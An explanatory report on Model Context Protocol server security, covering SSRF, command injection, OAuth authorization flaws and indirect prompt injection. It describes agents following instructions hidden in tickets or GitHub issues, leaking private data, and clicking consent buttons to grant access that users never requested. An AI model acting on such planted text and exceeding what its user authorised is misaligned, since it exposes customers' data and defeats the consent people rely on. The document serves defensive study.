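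The guidance says that clients running on a server "must" consider this risk, but it only recommends the individual protections: requiring encrypted connections, blocking private addresses, checking every redirect and sending requests through a proxy that refuses internal destinations. It also warns developers against writing their own address checks, because homemade code tends to miss unusual ways of writing the same address.

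The publisher's own login system may face the same problem. Some authorization servers identify an unfamiliar client by fetching a document from an address the client supplies. A malicious client can supply an internal address, so Model Context Protocol guidance recommends the same protections for these servers.

### Command injection

Some tools run another program. If the tool's code inserts an argument into a text command and passes it to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, a semicolon or quotation mark in the argument can start a new command. An attacker who supplies the argument can then do anything the server's account can do, including reading its credentials and the data they give access to.

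bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a computer, had this flaw in a tool for writing files. Sun and colleagues found that it inserted the caller's file path into a shell command with full administrator rights. Nothing in the tool's description suggested any danger, since writing a file seems to have little to do with running commands. bytebot runs in a container, which separates it from the rest of the machine, so the attacker would have gained control of the container.

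Popular and official servers have had such flaws too. *Breaking the Control Plane*, a 2026 talk at the TROOPERS conference, presented critical vulnerabilities in an MCP server that connects to Atlassian's workplace software and has more than four million downloads. The vulnerabilities let attackers forge outbound requests, control files and run commands. The security company CloudSEK lists three flaws in Anthropic's server for Git, a system for managing code, that an attacker could chain together to run code remotely.

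The remedy, similar to a parameterized query, is to give the operating system the program's name and its arguments as separate items, without using a shell, so a semicolon remains an ordinary character. Sun and colleagues consider this stronger than lists of permitted values or checks on file paths, which work only if the list is complete and the check comes after every other change to the text.

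### VIPER-MCP and the number of vulnerable servers

Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP, a program that searches for command injection, SSRF and path traversal. It first reads a server's source code without running it. It follows the value of each tool argument through the code and raises an alert if the value can reach any of 367 risky functions without passing through a suitable check. A second pass identifies which tool the faulty code belongs to.

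VIPER-MCP then tests whether a chatbot can trigger the flaw. A language model writes four differently worded requests, and an AI agent connected to a running copy of the server tries to carry them out. Monitoring code on the server records whether the attacker's text reaches the risky function. Another model scores each attempt on whether the agent chose the right tool and how far the text got. VIPER-MCP revises the best request and tries again. In the large scan, the researchers counted a flaw only if the attack had an observable effect.

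They collected 39,884 public code repositories containing MCP servers and confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, of which 67 had received CVE numbers by publication. They also compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of them:

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers missed | Safe servers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
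| VIPER-MCP | 10 of 130 (7.7%) | 0 of 130 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 of 130 (63.8%) | 56 of 130 (43.1%) |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 95 of 130 (73.1%) | 32 of 130 (24.6%) |

The 7.7% miss rate makes VIPER-MCP look better than it should, because VIPER-MCP had itself discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. The researchers attribute the misses to types of flaw that it does not look for, such as SQL injection, so all ten probably fall among the other 63 servers. That would make the miss rate about 16% on flaws that other people had found. Because VIPER-MCP does not look for SQL injection, it would also not have caught the Apache Doris flaw. Cisco's scanner did worse largely because it judges tools by their descriptions, which reveal little about the code.

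The 106 flaws amount to roughly one for every 376 repositories. This is a minimum, because VIPER-MCP does not check for login or permission flaws and cannot fully test a server that depends on an outside service it has no access to. The security company BlueRock analysed more than 7,000 MCP servers and found 36.7% vulnerable to SSRF, as CloudSEK reports. At that rate, the VIPER-MCP collection would contain more than 14,000 such servers. The samples differ, but the gap is so large that the two studies probably counted different things. BlueRock may have counted servers that could be vulnerable, while VIPER-MCP counted only flaws it demonstrated with an attack.

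In the tests, agents often rewrote suspicious arguments, for example by removing semicolons or replacing an odd project number with a normal one. This slowed the attacks but did not stop them, and one took eight rounds of rewording. When the most effective model wrote the requests, VIPER-MCP succeeded on 83 to 88 of the 130 vulnerable servers, whichever of five models acted as the agent. A publisher therefore can't rely on its subscribers' chatbots to filter out dangerous arguments.

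### The dispute over locally launched servers

A host starts a local server with a command from its configuration, which names a program and its arguments. The SDK runs the command and exchanges messages with the program through standard input and output (STDIO). In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this design a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in Anthropic's official SDKs.

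Researchers at OX, a software-security company, started with GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that let users add their own MCP servers. They entered commands that did not start an MCP server, and the SDK returned an error only after the commands had run. OX argues that every developer who uses the SDKs inherits this behaviour without warning, and that Anthropic could protect them all with one change.

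Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour. It said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic considers STDIO a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what they pass to it. LangChain, whose widely used library relies on the same code, also called the behaviour expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO. OX answered that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to discover the problem.

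Anthropic's argument is convincing when the program runs on a person's own computer. Someone who can edit the configuration can usually run programs anyway, and the function is meant to start programs. The argument is weaker when the command comes from someone other than the machine's owner, and OX Security documents several such cases. Letta, a platform for building AI agents, offered users only web connections in its interface, but its server also accepted STDIO configurations. The researchers ran commands on Letta's production servers by altering a request. Langflow accepted STDIO configurations from people who had not logged in.

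The agent in Windsurf, an AI code editor, could edit the file that lists MCP servers. In OX's demonstration, a user copied a prompt from a malicious website, and hidden instructions then led the agent to add a server to the file. The command ran without the user approving the change, which bears directly on Anthropic's point about permission. OX lists other editors as vulnerable, including Anthropic's Claude Code, but says that only Windsurf required no user interaction. Microsoft's researchers found a related problem in AutoGen Studio, a tool for prototyping agents. Untrusted web content opened by a browsing agent could reach a local MCP connection and start programs.

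OX proposed that the SDKs accept only commands declared in advance, or require developers to switch on a clearly labelled unsafe mode. Its own findings show that a list of permitted programs would not be enough, because the programs' arguments need to be set in advance too. Flowise, another tool for building agents, had such a list and removed special characters, but OX got around these protections because one permitted program has an option for running other commands.

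The figures in the dispute measure very different things:

| OX Security's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 150 million | Downloads of affected software, including repeat downloads |
| Up to 200,000 | OX's upper estimate of vulnerable installations |
| More than 7,000 | Servers that anyone on the internet can reach |
| 915 | Langflow installations visible on the internet |
| 6 | Live platforms on which OX ran commands |

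Only the last row counts systems on which OX demonstrated the attack. The largest figures are also inconsistent. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* gives 150 million downloads in its title but 50 million in its key findings. A downloaded copy is exploitable only if an outsider can influence the launch command. The publisher's server never launches another server, so using the SDK does not expose it to this attack. That would change if the publisher let subscribers add their own MCP servers through its website.

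## Authorization: whose permission a request carries

A server can require a login, run flawless code and still give one customer another customer's data. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what they may do. Authorization is harder for a chatbot's request than for an ordinary web page because the subscriber's client sends the request for her, using permission she has lent it, and the publisher's server may then call another company's service to get the answer. Each time one program passes the request to another, the request may end up carrying somebody else's permission.

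MCP's authorization rules rely on OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of the OAuth standard. OAuth separates the server that holds the data from the authorization server, which logs users in and issues access tokens. The publisher can run its own authorization server or rent one from a company that specialises in logins. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026), by an architect at the software company WSO2, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer.

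### From the first refusal to an access token

Suppose a subscriber named Anna adds the publisher's archive to her chatbot. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July specification's chapter on logins, her client first sends a request without a token. The publisher's server refuses it with the HTTP status 401. The client then fetches the two login documents described earlier, which is the step a malicious server can exploit for SSRF. The first document names the authorization servers the publisher trusts, so the client doesn't have to guess where Anna should log in, and a fraudster can't persuade her to type a false address.

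The second document comes from the authorization server and contains the server's identifier, called the issuer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to discard the document if this identifier differs from the one the client used to find it. Without this check, an attacker's login service could pass itself off as the publisher's.

Next, the authorization server has to identify the program making the request, so that it can show Anna which one it is and send the result of her login to the right place. If the chatbot's developer has registered with the publisher's authorization server in advance, the client uses the ID it received then. Otherwise, Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* gives a Client ID Metadata Document as the next choice. The client's ID is then a web address where its developer publishes a file with the client's name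 and redirect addresses, the places where it can receive the result of a login. The authorization server fetches this file and, as Model Context Protocol requires, checks that the ID in the file matches the file's address exactly and that the file lists the redirect address in the request. An attacker can copy a famous chatbot's ID but can't have the login result sent to another website, because the chatbot's file doesn't list that site.

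Before opening Anna's browser, the client prepares a proof key, known as PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). It generates a long random string, the verifier, and keeps it secret. It then computes a second value, the challenge, with the hash function SHA-256:

challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

Anyone with the verifier can compute the challenge, but recovering the verifier from the challenge is not feasible. The client sends the authorization server the challenge, the scopes it requests (the permissions the token will carry) and a `resource` parameter that identifies the publisher's MCP server.

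Anna's browser now shows the authorization server's page. She logs in there, so her password never reaches the chatbot, and chooses whether to let this client search the archive on her behalf. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a single-use authorization code. Another program might intercept the code on the way, so the client must send the authorization server both the code and the verifier to get an access token. The server hashes the verifier and issues the token only if the result matches the earlier challenge.

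### What the server checks on each request

The client sends the token in a header of every request. It must not put the token in the web address, since addresses often end up in logs. The July version has no sessions, so the publisher's server has to check the token each time. Many access tokens are signed statements with a few fields, and Anna's might contain these:

| Field | Content of Anna's token | What the publisher's server can learn from it |
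|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The publisher's authorization server | Whether a trusted party issued the token |
| `aud` (audience) | The publisher's MCP server | Whether the token is meant for this server |
| `exp` (expiry) | 10:20 this morning | Whether the token is still valid |
| `scope` | `archive:read` | Whether Anna's client may use this tool |
| `sub` (subject) | Anna's account number | Whose data the tool may return |

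If the token is invalid or has expired, the server answers with another 401. If the token is valid but lacks a necessary scope, the server should answer with a 403 and name the scope, so the client can ask Anna for it. Authorization servers should also issue short-lived tokens, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one.

### A token accepted by the wrong server

Suppose the company that runs the publisher's logins also runs logins for a free glossary of packaging terms, which has its own MCP server. Anna connects her chatbot to both. A dishonest glossary operator can take the token her client sends him and present it to the publisher. The token is unexpired and has a genuine signature from an issuer the publisher trusts. Only the `aud` field shows that it was meant for the glossary. If the publisher's server doesn't check that field, the operator may be able to read the archive as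 Anna.

Dissanayaka calls this audience confusion and describes it as the most common exploit in production, though she gives no count. To prevent it, the client must name the intended server in the `resource` parameter, and the publisher's server must reject any token issued for a different one. However, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, the parameter binds a token to its audience only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". A publisher that rents its login service should therefore send its own server a token issued for another server and check that the request fails.

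### Token passthrough

Suppose the publisher keeps its tickets with an outside helpdesk company. When a support employee asks for a ticket, the publisher's MCP server has to fetch it from the helpdesk's API. The specification forbids the server from forwarding the employee's token with that request, a practice called token passthrough, even though this would be the easiest solution.

Passthrough works only if one of the two services accepts a token issued for the other, or if the token names no audience. Model Context Protocol lists several consequences. A client whose token works at the helpdesk can go there directly and avoid the publisher's rate limits and monitoring. The helpdesk's logs may attribute requests to the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate. An attacker who breaks into one service can use the tokens found there at the other.

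The publisher's server must instead obtain a separate token from the helpdesk's authorization server, which makes it the client in a second OAuth flow. Zhou and colleagues tested the logins of 119 live servers and found a second flow in 81 of them. This keeps the tokens apart, but the server must check that the same person and program are involved in both flows.

### The confused-deputy attack

A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its own authority, or another user's, for someone who lacks it. The publisher's MCP server can become one when it acts as a proxy, passing requests from chatbots to the helpdesk. The attack needs four conditions:

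- The proxy uses one fixed ID, called a static client ID, at the helpdesk's authorization server, whichever chatbot is behind the request.
- Any new client can register itself with the proxy.
- The helpdesk's authorization server sets a cookie after the user's first consent and does not ask again.
- The proxy doesn't ask for consent itself.

In the account by Model Context Protocol, applied here to the publisher, the attack proceeds in this order:

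1. A support employee connects her chatbot through the proxy in the normal way and consents on the helpdesk's page.
2. The helpdesk's authorization server sets a cookie in her browser that records her consent for the proxy's static ID.
3. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, giving the attacker's website as its redirect address, and sends the employee a link that starts a login for this client.
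4. She clicks the link, and her browser still has the cookie.
5. The helpdesk's authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
6. The proxy completes its login at the helpdesk and sends an authorization code of its own to the attacker's website.
7. The attacker exchanges this code for an access token for the proxy.
8. The attacker can now use the helpdesk's API as the employee.

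PKCE does not stop this attack, because the attacker started the login and so knows the verifier. The audience check does not stop it either, because the token is for the right server. The helpdesk has a record of the employee's consent to the proxy, but only the proxy has the information showing that a different client is now using it.

The remedy is per-client consent. The proxy must show its own consent page before it sends the browser to the helpdesk, and must store the answer separately for each user and client. The page must name the client, the helpdesk permissions it requests and the redirect address. After clicking the attacker's link, the employee would see a request from a program she has never used, with a redirect address she doesn't recognize.

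The proxy uses a random value called `state` to match the helpdesk's response to the browser that started the login. If it stores this value in a cookie, it must set the cookie only after the employee approves on the consent page. Otherwise, an attacker can bypass that page with a specially crafted link.

### Open client registration

Zhou and colleagues also found a simpler attack that needs neither a proxy nor an old cookie. At 114 of the 119 servers, anyone could register a client with any redirect address. An attacker registers a client with a redirect address on a website they control, then sends the victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim approves, the authorization server sends her code to the attacker. One of these servers gave AI coding tools access to the error reports of customers' applications (CVE-2026-26390).

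At 72 servers, the consent page did not show the redirect address, so even a careful user could not have noticed where the authorization code was going. At 81 servers, a client could omit PKCE or switch to a weaker form that doesn't hash the verifier. Every server had at least one flaw, and the researchers confirmed 325 flaws by hand, using only their own accounts.

These results cover only MCP servers with OAuth that offer automatic registration, the feature behind the most common flaw. The researchers started with 2,428 servers with OAuth and kept the 1,118 that offered automatic registration, because they couldn't automate the tests for the rest. Removing duplicates, failed connections and servers with strict company access controls left 119. The PKCE result depends less on this selection. An earlier study of 100 OAuth providers, cited by the researchers, found that PKCE could be bypassed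 at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The two percentages have different denominators, but they suggest that the problem is common in OAuth generally.

Client ID Metadata Documents reduce this risk. An attacker can still publish a file that gives a client a trustworthy name, but the file's address reveals its domain. The authorization server can show this domain to the user or accept only domains it knows. The Model Context Protocol proposal for these documents describes trust as coming from the client's domain.

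This helps less when a chatbot runs on the user's own computer and receives codes at a local address. A malicious program on that computer can give the real chatbot's ID and listen at its own local address, and the consent page will show the real chatbot's name. Authorization servers should display an extra warning for local addresses, but the warning also appears during legitimate logins, so users may learn to ignore it.

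### The mix-up attack

A client can also send a genuine code to the wrong authorization server. Suppose Anna tries to connect her chatbot to another MCP server run by an attacker, who also runs an authorization server. When the login starts, the attacker's authorization server redirects her browser to the publisher's login page. If she approves there, the publisher's authorization server returns a code to her client. Her client has recorded this login as being with the attacker's authorization server, so it sends the code there, and the attacker exchanges it for a token to the publisher's archive. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the client sends the verifier along with the code.

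The July specification requires clients to record the issuer before they open the browser. The authorization server should include its own identifier, `iss`, when it returns the code. Before sending the code anywhere, the client must compare that identifier with the recorded issuer, character by character. In the example, the response contains the identifier of the publisher's authorization server, but the client recorded the attacker's, so the client stops.

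The specification only recommends that authorization servers include `iss`. If a server omits it and has not announced support for it, the client proceeds without the check. A future version of the protocol is expected to make `iss` mandatory. Until then, the publisher has to make sure its login service sends `iss`, because Anna's client can't protect the publisher's codes without it.

### Handles and session IDs

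The handles that replaced protocol sessions are safe only if the server doesn't treat them as proof of identity. In the Model Context Protocol, state handle hijacking means that someone obtains or guesses another user's handle and the server accepts it. If the publisher's server compiles long reports in the background, it should store each report under both its handle and the user ID from the verified token, so that the handle doesn't work with anyone else's token. Long random handles that expire are harder to guess, but the server still needs this check because handles can leak.

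Session IDs in older versions of the protocol carried the same risk, and developers could inherit it from the SDK. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52869* describes a flaw in MCP's Python SDK that let callers bypass session authorization. Version 1.27.2 fixes the flaw, but hosted gateways where many users share one OAuth client need a further change. Their developers also have to pass the user's identity from the token to the SDK, which otherwise separates sessions only by client.

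A different fault in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the TypeScript SDK could send one client's responses to another. This happened when a developer reused a single server object for several connections, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026). A stricter login would not have prevented this, because both clients could be legitimate.

### Scopes broader than the task

Even a correct OAuth flow can produce a token that grants too much access. Suppose the publisher defines three scopes: `archive:read`, `tickets:read` and `tickets:reply`. Anna needs only the first, and the publisher's server can name that scope when it refuses her client's first request. If it names no scope, the client requests every scope the publisher lists as supported. The Model Context Protocol's rationale is that a general-purpose chatbot can't know which permissions it will need, and that the authorization server and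 the user can decide during consent. But Anna knows less about the scopes than the publisher does, and she mainly wants to search the archive.

Someone who steals a token with all three scopes can use all of them, and so can a model that follows instructions hidden in a document. The publisher should therefore list only the scopes needed for basic use and request others when a tool requires them. This is called step-up authorization. When a support employee first asks her chatbot to answer a ticket, the server replies that the token lacks `tickets:reply`. The client then reopens the login page, where she can approve or refuse the additional scope.

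Step-up authorization limits the chatbot's permissions at first, but they tend to accumulate. Each time the client needs a new scope, it should request that scope together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. The specification describes no step for removing a scope when a task is finished. By the end of the week, the employee's chatbot may have every scope she has ever needed, and the token doesn't show the server which of them today's task requires.

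### One database account for every user

A scope describes a kind of action, such as reading tickets, but usually doesn't specify which tickets. Suppose the publisher lets subscribers read their own tickets through `read_ticket`, and Anna's client has obtained the scope `tickets:read`. Her ticket, number 4181, mentions a similar complaint in ticket 4182, and her chatbot tries to open that one too.

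The token has a trusted issuer, the right audience, a valid expiry time and the necessary scope. The server accepts the request and queries the database. It uses its own database account, which can read every ticket because the same server works for all subscribers:

```sql
SELECT text FROM tickets WHERE id = 4182;
```

The database returns another customer's ticket, with her name and invoice. Anna had consented to her chatbot reading tickets, and no one had forged or stolen anything. However, the permission that opened ticket 4182 was the server's, not Anna's. The server has acted as a confused deputy without an attacker being involved. The remedy is to use the last field of Anna's token, the subject, in the query:

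```sql
SELECT text FROM tickets
WHERE id = 4182 AND customer_id = :customer_from_token;
```

The query now returns nothing. Support employees need to read other people's tickets, so the server should check their role and use a separate query for them. The publisher could also give each subscriber a separate database account, but thousands of accounts would be hard to manage.

A real case similar to the publisher's occurred in n8n-MCP, a server that helps AI assistants work with the workflow automation tool n8n. When several organisations shared one installation, any logged-in tenant could read the others' stored workflow backups, including authorization headers, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-54052 Detail*. Tenants could also delete one another's backups. Version 2.56.1 fixed the flaw.

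A server can also check the first caller correctly and then fail to check later ones. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that MCP servers commonly save one authorization result and reuse it for later tool calls, whoever makes them. If the publisher's server did this, a subscriber could gain access to tickets in the afternoon because a support employee had logged in that morning.

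### How the rules changed, 2024 to 2026

Software written for older versions of the specification may lack protections that are now mandatory. The table draws on the history by Zhou and colleagues and, for the last row, on Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

| Version | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE; Dynamic Client Registration recommended |
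| June 2025 | Discovery of the authorization server through the MCP server; tokens bound to one audience |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents preferred over Dynamic Client Registration |
| July 2026 | Issuer check for clients; client credentials tied to the authorization server that issued them; Dynamic Client Registration deprecated; protocol sessions removed |

Dynamic Client Registration is the automatic registration that Zhou and colleagues tested. It was needed because developers can't register every chatbot in advance with every authorization server, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. But it requires the authorization server to keep a record of every program that registers, and many operators accepted any redirect address. With a metadata document, the client's developer publishes the information once, and any authorization server can fetch it. Deprecated features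 stay in the specification for at least twelve months, so the older method will remain for some time.

In an ordinary OAuth flow, each employee approves each connection. The November 2025 update added Cross App Access, which moves this decision to the organisation, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026). *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*, by the developer Raj (2026), dates the release of the resulting extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, to 18 June 2026. The employer approves a set of servers in its own login system, which then vouches for the employee to each server's authorization server.

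This should make it harder for an attacker to trick employees into approving a malicious connection, because the employer decides which servers they can use. But one administrator's mistake then affects the whole company, and employees may not know what their chatbots can reach. The extension doesn't help the publisher with its subscribers, because they have no common employer.

Authorization is still optional in the July 2026 version, so the strict rules on audiences and tokens apply only to servers that adopt it. Some researchers describe OAuth as mandatory for remote servers, which overstates the requirement.

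### How many servers use OAuth

The table compares the scan by Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, with two surveys that used different samples:

| Survey | Sample | No authentication | Fixed token or key | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrix, October 2025 | Over 5,200 open-source servers | 12% required no credentials | 53% | 8.5% |
| Bloomberry, February 2026 | 1,412 servers run by companies | 38.7% | Not given | Not given |
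| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% | 29.00% | 30.45% |

The first row comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study by the security company Astrix. The rise in OAuth from 8.5% to 30.45% probably reflects differences between the samples more than progress. Astrix studied published code rather than live servers, and much of that code may run only on a developer's own machine. A server run that way may need an API key for an outside service without requiring its own users to log in.

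Bloomberry's survey (2026) found a figure close to theirs for servers with no authentication, although it covers only servers that companies run for outside users. Some of these servers may offer only public information. Bloomberry also found that half of the companies with an MCP server have no public API. Many of them may never have had to authorize other people's programs before setting up an MCP server.

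A hosting company can decide for its customers whether to require a login. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers among those hosted by Smithery, which puts its own OAuth login in front of every server. Of the servers hosted elsewhere, 35% were open. Although that is only seven servers, Smithery's login plausibly explains the difference, because its customers don't have to build their own. The login does not stop a badly written query from giving a logged-in user another customer's tickets.

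### One consent for many actions

Anna consents once, when she connects her chatbot. The chatbot may then call the publisher's tools hundreds of times, for tasks she had not thought of when she clicked "Approve". Dissanayaka points out that OAuth establishes whether a grant is valid but not whether the user still wants what the agent is doing with it. Asking for consent on every call would not solve this, because Anna would soon approve the requests without reading them.

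Consent also depends on a person clicking the button, but some agents operate a web browser for their users and can click it themselves. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested agents built on two commercial models on a mock website running on the researchers' own machine. The researchers placed a two-sentence note on a page that the agent would read while doing another task. In the main evaluation, without a defence, all 73 attack runs led to the agent taking an action the user had never mentioned, either approving access for an outside program or registering an address to which the site would send data.

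The researchers then told one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, that only the user's task could authorize a grant, but seven of ten consent attacks still succeeded. The researchers propose giving the service a description of what the task permits and having it check every requested grant against that description, which requires no change to the model. The publisher would then refuse to grant `tickets:reply` to a chatbot whose task was to search the archive. However, someone has to describe the task accurately beforehand, and a support employee who asks her chatbot to "deal with the tickets" has already permitted it to read them and send replies.

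## Instructions hidden in the content a chatbot reads

An outsider can exploit that permission by putting instructions in a message that the employee's chatbot will read. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, requires no account, stolen token or flaw in the publisher's code. Unlike the leak routes described so far, it can expose data even when every login and permission check works as intended.

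### How a ticket summary can leak other tickets

The first section described a complaint, sent through the publisher's contact form, that tells any AI assistant to include other customers' tickets in its reply. Suppose this complaint is ticket 4190, and an employee asks her chatbot only to summarise the ten newest tickets. The model calls `read_ticket` ten times, which brings the complaint and nine ordinary tickets into the context window. If the model follows the complaint's instructions, it may not need to look up more tickets, because it already has nine customers' names, email addresses and invoices. It sends them to the outsider with `post_reply`, then writes the summary the employee asked for.

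The publisher's server can check every one of these calls and find nothing wrong:

| Check | Why the calls pass |
|---|---|
| Token | The employee's token is valid and names the publisher's server as its audience |
| Scope | Her job requires both `tickets:read` and `tickets:reply` |
| Access to each ticket | Support staff may read all tickets |
| Arguments | The ticket numbers are numbers, and the reply is ordinary text |
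| Recipient | `post_reply` writes only to the person who opened the ticket |

A summary doesn't require a reply, so the last call should look odd. But the server can't detect the mismatch because it receives only the tool calls, not the employee's request. A request to approve `tickets:reply` might make her suspicious, but a chatbot that has been answering tickets all week probably has that scope already. The host could also show her the reply before sending it, which would stop the leak if she read it.

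### Willison's three conditions

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gave a simple test for this risk. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data:

- The model has access to private data.
- The model reads untrusted content, which means any text or image that an attacker can control.
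- The model has a way to send data out.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the theft fails. For example, a chatbot that reads strangers' messages and can send email can embarrass its owner, but it can't leak private data it has no access to. The conditions apply only to theft, though. Hidden instructions can still make a model delete tickets or change an invoice even if it can't send data out.

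The publisher's server meets all three conditions by itself, and `read_ticket` meets the first two, because tickets contain private data and strangers write them. A subscriber who uses only `search_archive` is much safer. The archive is private, but the publisher's staff wrote it, and the server gives her chatbot no tool for sending anything.

That changes if Anna, the subscriber from the previous section, also connects her email. Anyone can send her a message, and her chatbot can now send messages too. An attacker could email her instructions that tell the chatbot to search the archive and forward the reports. The publisher has changed nothing and can't see that she has connected another server. Willison's main complaint about MCP is that it encourages people to combine tools like this. The maker of a single product can close off the ways data might leave it, but nobody can do that for a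 combination a user has put together.

### Exits for data

Vendors usually respond to such leaks by blocking the route through which the data leaves. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, and says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly in this way. The model may still follow the hidden instructions, but it can no longer send the data it finds to the attacker.

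The most obvious way for private data to leave is through a tool that writes or posts. Such tools include email, `post_reply` and any other tool that puts text where the attacker can read it. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which private data left through tools that edit a shared page, create a document or add an entry to a project tracker. A user might approve such a call without thinking of it as sending a message.

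Web requests are a less obvious way to leak data. To open a web page, a tool sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and the address can contain extra text. If the model adds a customer's name to the end of an address on the attacker's website, the attacker can read the name in the site's log, even if the page doesn't exist.

The chatbot's answer can also leak data. If it contains an image stored on another website, the host may fetch the image to display it, which sends that website the image's address, including any data the model has put in the address. This can happen without the user clicking anything. A link with a harmless label can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click it.

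Search queries can also leak data, because they go to whoever runs the search. Fewer attackers can use this route, since they must run the search service or be able to read its records, but almost anyone can offer a search tool through MCP. To the publisher, `search_archive` is a tool that only reads data, but it also sends Anna's search phrase to another company. If hidden instructions led her chatbot to put a client's name in that phrase, the publisher would receive it even if Anna had disabled every tool that writes data.

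### GitHub: a public bug report and private code

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets a chatbot read issues, read code and propose changes.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test by two researchers at Invariant Labs, a Swiss security company. They set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. In the public one, they posted an issue complaining that the project's author deserved more recognition. It asked the reader to collect information about the author from all of that person's repositories and add it to the project.

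The researchers, acting as the user, then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The model read the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read if the repository is public. The pull request included the names of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the user asked about one public repository, but the server worked with the whole account. Invariant Labs recommended limiting a chatbot to one repository per session. By default, the host, Claude Desktop, asks users to confirm each tool call. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, careful checking would prevent the leak, but the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow".

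Invariant Labs also said that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server, because the server's code had worked correctly. GitHub has still added three protections. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls to public repositories for secrets such as credentials. It blocks calls that contain them, although most users can override the block. In December, GitHub (2025) started removing invisible characters and other hidden text from issues before the model reads them. It also introduced Lockdown mode, an optional setting that withholds content in public repositories if the person who wrote it doesn't have permission to change the code.

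The first two safeguards would probably not have stopped the Invariant Labs attack, because a salary or a plan to move abroad doesn't look like a credential, and the instructions in the issue were visible. Lockdown mode would have stopped it, because the attacker had no permission to change the code. But lockdown mode also hides bug reports from strangers, so a programmer who wants a summary of those reports can't use it.

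Lockdown mode, which is meant to protect against hidden instructions, was later found to have introduced an authorization flaw. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* includes a 2026 entry on the flaw, which affected servers that several people share over HTTP. To decide whose content to withhold, the server checked permissions with the credentials of the first user who had logged in, regardless of who made the request.

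### Supabase: a support ticket and the whole database

Researchers at General Analysis imagined a developer who keeps customers' support tickets in Supabase, a database service for websites and apps, and connects the database to Cursor, an AI code editor. The developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. One of them contains instructions to read a table of access tokens for other services and copy the tokens into the ticket, where the customer who wrote it can read them.

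Supabase's row-level security can limit each database user to certain rows of a table. The assistant in the demonstration used an account named `service_role`, which is exempt from these limits. Listing tickets didn't require access to a table of tokens, so the account had far more access than it needed. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) points out that one server supplied all three conditions, as GitHub's had. He adds that read-only mode, which Supabase's documentation already recommended, would have stopped the leak by preventing the assistant from writing to the ticket.

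Supabase responded in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, which remains fully enforced, but conceded that the server may run with higher privileges, "as was this case". The distinction makes no difference to the developer's customers. Supabase had also added warnings to query results telling the model not to follow instructions in the data, and it reported that such measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it.

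Supabase's main advice was never to connect an AI agent directly to production data, meaning the live data of real customers, and to use test databases or anonymised copies instead. This would have prevented the leak in the demonstration, but it doesn't help the publisher, whose employees need the chatbot to read live tickets.

Supabase recommends enabling read-only mode by default in its current documentation, but the user has to set it in the server's address. The mode also only stops data from leaving through that server. If the developer has connected email or a tool for opening web pages, the tokens can still leak through those.

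### Atlassian: an outsider's request and an engineer's permissions

The third case is the most similar to the publisher's. Atlassian makes Jira Service Management, a support-desk product in which customers submit requests and a company's staff answer them. In May 2025, it released an MCP server for its products. A month later, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025), from the network-security company Cato Networks, showed how an outsider could use the server to obtain internal data.

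In one demonstration, an outsider submits a ticket containing instructions, and a support engineer processes it with Claude through Atlassian's MCP server. The model follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions, collects internal data that the outsider should not see, and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider reads it. The outsider never connects to the MCP server, so making its login stricter would not have helped.

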